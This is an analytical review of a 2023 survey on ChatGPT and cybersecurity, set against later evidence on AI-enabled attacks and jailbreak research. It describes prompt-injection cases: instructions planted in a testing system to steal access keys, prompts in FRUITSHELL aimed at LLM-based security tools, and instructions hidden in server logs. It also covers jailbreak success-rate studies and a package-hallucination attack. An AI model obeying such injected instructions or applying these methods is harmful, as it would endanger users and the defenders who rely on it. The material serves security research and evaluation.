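*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Malware development was the most common purpose, at 560 accounts (67%), so the survey's emphasis on malicious code was justified. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, spreading from one compromised machine to others. Recorded phishing activity fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year.

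The researchers also included only those accounts with enough detail to classify. They scored each account for risk, and the share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves. They acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the rise.

Guru and colleagues sorted the activity with MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that Charan and colleagues had used in 2023, and found that it has no entry for an agent linking techniques together and deciding what to do next. The Chinese espionage group was dangerous because it used an agent this way. It received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk users. Asking a chatbot for one technique at a time would not reveal this danger, nor would the survey's approach of asking for one malicious product at a time.

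The most recent warnings focus on autonomous attacks. In September, *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that attackers were automating stages of their operations with less human direction. In November, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (Google, 2026), a notice that also promotes a Google security product, announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived".

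### Finding unknown flaws

The survey predicted that models would help both attackers and defenders find weaknesses in software by comparing new code with known vulnerabilities. By 2026, models could do more. In May, Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computer systems, although the attacker still needed a valid password. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the tool's logic, a kind of error that conventional scanners are poor at detecting.

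Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's style, including textbook formatting and an invented severity score. It had "high confidence" in this conclusion but did not identify the model. Criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this.

The survey's view that attackers would need considerable expertise has held up less well. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that had AI agents search for flaws in network equipment around the clock. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month. Two of the members were undergraduates, though not beginners, as one had interned at a security company. Even so, a small team could now run research that once required many specialists.

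Defenders benefit from the same abilities. Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to find vulnerabilities and another, CodeMender, to repair them. Gupta and colleagues had suggested that GPT-4 could do both, by reviewing code for security flaws and proposing safer versions.

Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they can install the fix before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says opportunistic criminals' methods include rushing to exploit newly patched flaws, and argues that AI has increased the scale and severity of their attacks.

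### AI systems as targets

Gupta and colleagues treated prompt injection mainly as a way to expose hidden instructions or spread misinformation, but criminals have since used it to steal. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that placed malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which exposed the company's access keys for several AI services. The group used the stolen keys to continue its attacks at the victim's expense, and went on to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

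Prompt injection also threatens the defensive uses that the survey recommends. An attacker controls part of what a server log records, such as the web address requested, and could put instructions there for a chatbot that reads the log. The authors do not describe including such instructions in their log test, and they do not mention the risk when they propose using GPT-4 to detect malware. By 2025, attackers were trying prompt injection against defensive tools. Google found that FRUITSHELL, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, contained prompts designed to get it past security tools based on language models.

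## How was the survey received, and did it shape jailbreak research?

The survey was widely read, but there is little sign that it shaped how researchers study jailbreaks. When it appeared, other groups were already measuring how often jailbreaks succeed, and later methods resemble theirs more than the survey's. Its authors have since moved towards measurement too.

### Press, award and citations

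At least two news sites covered the survey, but with the same text. Cyber Security News' *ChatGPT to ThreatGPT* opens with a short history of machine learning before discussing the paper. A brief on OODA Loop has the same opening and points to a "full analysis" with the same title.

In 2024, Tennessee Tech's College of Engineering gave Gupta its annual Kinslow Engineering Research Award for the best faculty paper in a professional journal. The award shows that the university thought highly of the paper, but it is not an outside judgement of the methods. Tennessee Tech reported then that the paper had 200 citations and more than 50,000 downloads, or about 250 downloads per citation. Many of those readers were probably students or security staff who would never publish research that could cite it. The university did not say which index its citation count came from, and indexes differ in whether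 they count preprints and theses.

*Generative AI Mutability in Cybersecurity* (Oliveira, Lousã and Morais, 2025), a bibliometric review, analysed 154 publications from The Lens, a search platform for scholarly work. It ranked *IEEE Access*, the journal that published the survey, as the most influential source, with 12 papers and 1,333 citations by December 2025. That is an average of about 111 citations per paper, so the survey's 200 by 2024 was a lot. The comparison is loose because the search also picked up papers from bioinformatics journals, and "drug design" appears among the themes.

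### What do citing papers use it for?

Three papers illustrate how others have used the survey. They were not chosen at random, and three out of at least 200 are too few to show what is typical.

Oliveira and colleagues cite the survey as background in their introduction, for the claim that generative AI makes it cheaper to produce content, alter code and automate work on a large scale. The survey's demonstrations make this claim plausible, but Gupta and colleagues did not compare the cost of an attack with and without ChatGPT. Oliveira and colleagues rely on other work when they discuss malware that rewrites itself, the subject of the survey's boldest claims. Their main example is BlackMamba, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a keylogger (a program that records what someone types).

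*Cyberdefense Powered by Generative AI*, a general review of defensive uses, lists the survey in its references near entries on threat intelligence, attack simulation, and resilience. A broad survey is convenient here because one reference covers the whole subject.

The third paper, on jailbreaks, is *SoK* by Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025). It reviews 272 studies of prompt-based attacks on language models and defences against them. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of paper that organises a research field. They first posted it in October 2025 and last updated their collection of studies in May 2026. A table comparing earlier work includes a survey by "Gupta et al.", almost certainly the Tennessee Tech one. The table shows that the survey has at least partial coverage of attacks and defences, but no coverage of model vulnerabilities (the weaknesses that attacks exploit)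 and no empirical evaluation.

None of the 12 works that the table labels as surveys has an evaluation, so the last entry does not single out this survey. The entry on vulnerabilities is also fair. Gupta and colleagues suggest why particular jailbreaks work, for example because a model can simulate personas, but they do not classify the underlying weaknesses. Six of the other surveys in the table do cover vulnerabilities.

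Hong and colleagues' categories partly match the survey's. Their "role-play exploitation" is close to character play, and their "intent concealment", which includes academic and hypothetical framings, overlaps with reverse psychology. They also have a category for leaks of hidden instructions, which would fit the Bing Chat attack. They let one attack carry several labels, which avoids the survey's problem of deciding whether DAN counts as character play. But when they describe these categories, they cite papers other than the survey as examples. The categories most likely resemble the survey's because both teams were describing the same well-known attacks.

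### From collecting jailbreaks to measuring them

The dates also make a large influence unlikely. Liu and colleagues had already published their jailbreak tests when Gupta and colleagues posted their preprint in July 2023, and Wei and colleagues published their own tests that month.

Broad overviews were also common that summer. *Unveiling Security, Privacy, and Ethical Concerns of ChatGPT* (2023), also from July, describes how attackers could exploit ChatGPT's tendency to invent software packages. An attacker asks a programming question, finds a package in the answer that does not exist, and publishes a malicious package under that name. When another user asks the same question, ChatGPT may recommend the package, which now exists. Because several teams were covering ChatGPT's risks at the same time, similar content is weak evidence that one paper influenced another.

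In August 2023, Shen, Chen and colleagues posted *Do Anything Now*, a study of jailbreak prompts that people shared online. Its first version used six months of data, so the collection must have begun well before the Tennessee Tech preprint appeared. The final version covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. The researchers grouped similar prompts into 131 communities and tested prompts from the larger ones on questions from 13 forbidden areas. Five prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one had been online for more than 240 days.

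The study by Shen, Chen and colleagues and the Tennessee Tech survey both started from prompts that hobbyists had invented. The study also showed how long a prompt stayed in circulation and how often it worked, which readers can't learn from the survey's list of named methods.

Counting successes raised the problem of what to count. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) addressed it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They had tried to reproduce a published result in which translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. The model did respond, but often with vague or useless answers. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, therefore gives a refusal a score of zero and rates any other answer on how specific and convincing it is:

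score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

Each rating runs from 1 to 5, and the score runs from 0 to 1. When the researchers tested 37 jailbreaks, the ones that best overcame refusals also tended to make the model less capable. So a jailbreak that looks very successful when only refusals count as failures may give an attacker little of value.

The survey's malware demonstrations have the same problem, since ChatGPT stopped refusing but often supplied only an outline of the code. Gupta and colleagues had no scale for rating such answers.

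By then, researchers were also testing defensive uses. *Review of Generative AI Methods in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites a 2023 evaluation of how well ChatGPT detects vulnerabilities and another of how well it classifies descriptions of them.

### What does a success rate depend on?

Hong and colleagues argue that a success rate describes a complete test, not the attack alone. They write the test as ⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩: the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge that decides which answers are harmful. Two results are directly comparable only if all five match, including their settings.

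They tested 11 models with 20 attacks, nine defences and three automated judges. Six of the models were commercial services or similar, which the researchers could reach only by sending requests. The other five were smaller models that they could run and inspect themselves. Some attacks and defences need access to a model's internal workings, so the six remote models faced only 16 of the attacks and five of the defences. Counting "no attack" and "no defence" as settings too, this gives:

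(6 × 17 × 6) + (5 × 21 × 10) = 1,662 combinations

The test used 100 harmful requests for each combination, producing 166,200 records. Models often answered one half of the requests without a jailbreak, and rarely answered the other half.

The table shows the percentage of requests that produced harmful answers from seven of the models, with no added defence. The last two columns cover the 16 attacks that work on any model.

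| Model | Plain request | Average across attacks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.0 | 9.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 38.9 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0 | 49.2 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 44.0 | 97.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2 | 24.8 | 71.0 |

GPT-5.2 has the lowest average, but GPTFUZZER, an automated attack that adapts its prompts to the model's responses, still succeeded for 41.8% of the requests. Most attacks that only rewrote the request in a fixed way had almost no effect.

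A low attack success rate does not always mean that a model is safe. Ministral-8B, for example, answered more than half of the plain requests, but on average only about a quarter when an attack was used. Some attacks disguise a request as computer code, reversed text or a picture made of characters, and small models often failed to understand the disguised request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo had with Base64 in Wei and colleagues' tests.

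An attack's success also depends on its settings. ABJAttack, for example, uses a second language model to help write its prompts. Against Qwen3-8B, it succeeded on 27% of requests when the helper was Qwen3-8B itself and on 61% when the helper was Vicuna-13B, an older model with weaker safety training. GPT-5.2 was a worse helper than Vicuna-13B, partly because it refused to help in 14% of cases.

The grading can affect the results even more. Hong and colleagues graded the saved ABJAttack answers twice with HarmBench's automatic judge, which compares each answer with a description of the forbidden behaviour. The judge marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful when the description was the full attack prompt, but only 3% to 18% of the same answers when it was the original request.

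Defences can also look better than they are when a test uses only harmful requests. A simple output filter cut the average success rate on the six remote models from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered their accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 60.6 percentage points, mostly by blocking legitimate answers.

By this standard, the survey leaves most details of its informal demonstrations unspecified. Anyone who repeated them now and got a different result couldn't tell whether the model or the test had changed.

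### The authors' later work

Three of the survey's five authors, Akiri, Aryal and Gupta, later co-wrote a more systematic study of the subject. Akiri, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*, tested nine models or model versions, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and two releases of DeepSeek V3. They wrote prompts for 24 categories of harm, 17 concerned with safety and seven with security, and published the prompts. Human experts graded the answers.

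The study combines how often a model refuses and how often it gives a harmful answer into a single Risk Severity Index. Akiri and colleagues note that earlier evaluation frameworks, by Jindal and colleagues, already used both measures. The study's table of ten earlier works does not include the 2023 survey, so even when the survey's authors turned to measurement, they seem to have drawn more on other researchers' methods than on the survey.

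Some of the old findings reappear in the paper. Some models answered requests they would otherwise have blocked when the researchers labelled the requests "fictional" or "educational". Many also produced samples of polymorphic malware and attack payloads. The terminology is still unsettled, as the paper lists jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in one place and as a separate attack in another.

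The 2025 paper fixes one of the survey's clearest faults by giving each model's release date and how the researchers accessed it. But they used Claude through its programming interface, GPT-4o and Gemini through websites, and several other models as downloads. If a website adds its own filter, the comparison measures the filter along with the model. The researchers also designed their prompts to get past DeepSeek's restrictions and then tried them on the other models. This is a good way to test whether jailbreaks transfer, but it could make DeepSeek look worse than its competitors, since no prompts were designed specifically for those models.

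Gupta and Aryal's next survey, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), ranks AI systems by autonomy, from 0 for a single fixed response to 4 for a system that plans, acts and learns continuously. It places ordinary generative AI at level 1, so most of what the 2023 survey tested belongs near the bottom of the scale. The risks it covers now include attackers who corrupt an agent's long-term memory, agents that collude, and errors that spread from one agent to another.

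They say that earlier work lacked a "holistic view" of agentic AI in cybersecurity, much as the 2023 authors had said of generative AI. This time they support the claim with a table of 15 related surveys, which doesn't include the 2023 survey, and explain how each differs from theirs.

Lazer and colleagues also built three small prototypes, all using a lightweight Mistral model on their own computers. In the first, one agent read a description of a computer system and proposed an attack, and another proposed defences. After two rounds, the attacker had moved from a known flaw in web server software to phishing and polymorphic malware. Neither agent carried out its proposals, so the exercise shows that a model can write a plausible plan, as the 2023 survey had already shown.

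Unlike the 2023 demonstrations, the other two prototypes had correct answers known in advance and a conventional method for comparison. One agent sorted security alerts by whether they needed attention. It found every real threat, while a set of fixed rules found 75% of them, and neither raised a false alarm. With only six alerts, 75% means that four were real threats and the rules found three, so the agent found only one more threat than the rules did.

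The last prototype looked for suspicious network traffic in artificial data. The agent had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the conventional detectors. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The agent also had notes describing signs of an attack and harmless patterns such as scheduled backups. The conventional detectors had only the traffic statistics, so the notes may explain some or all of the difference.
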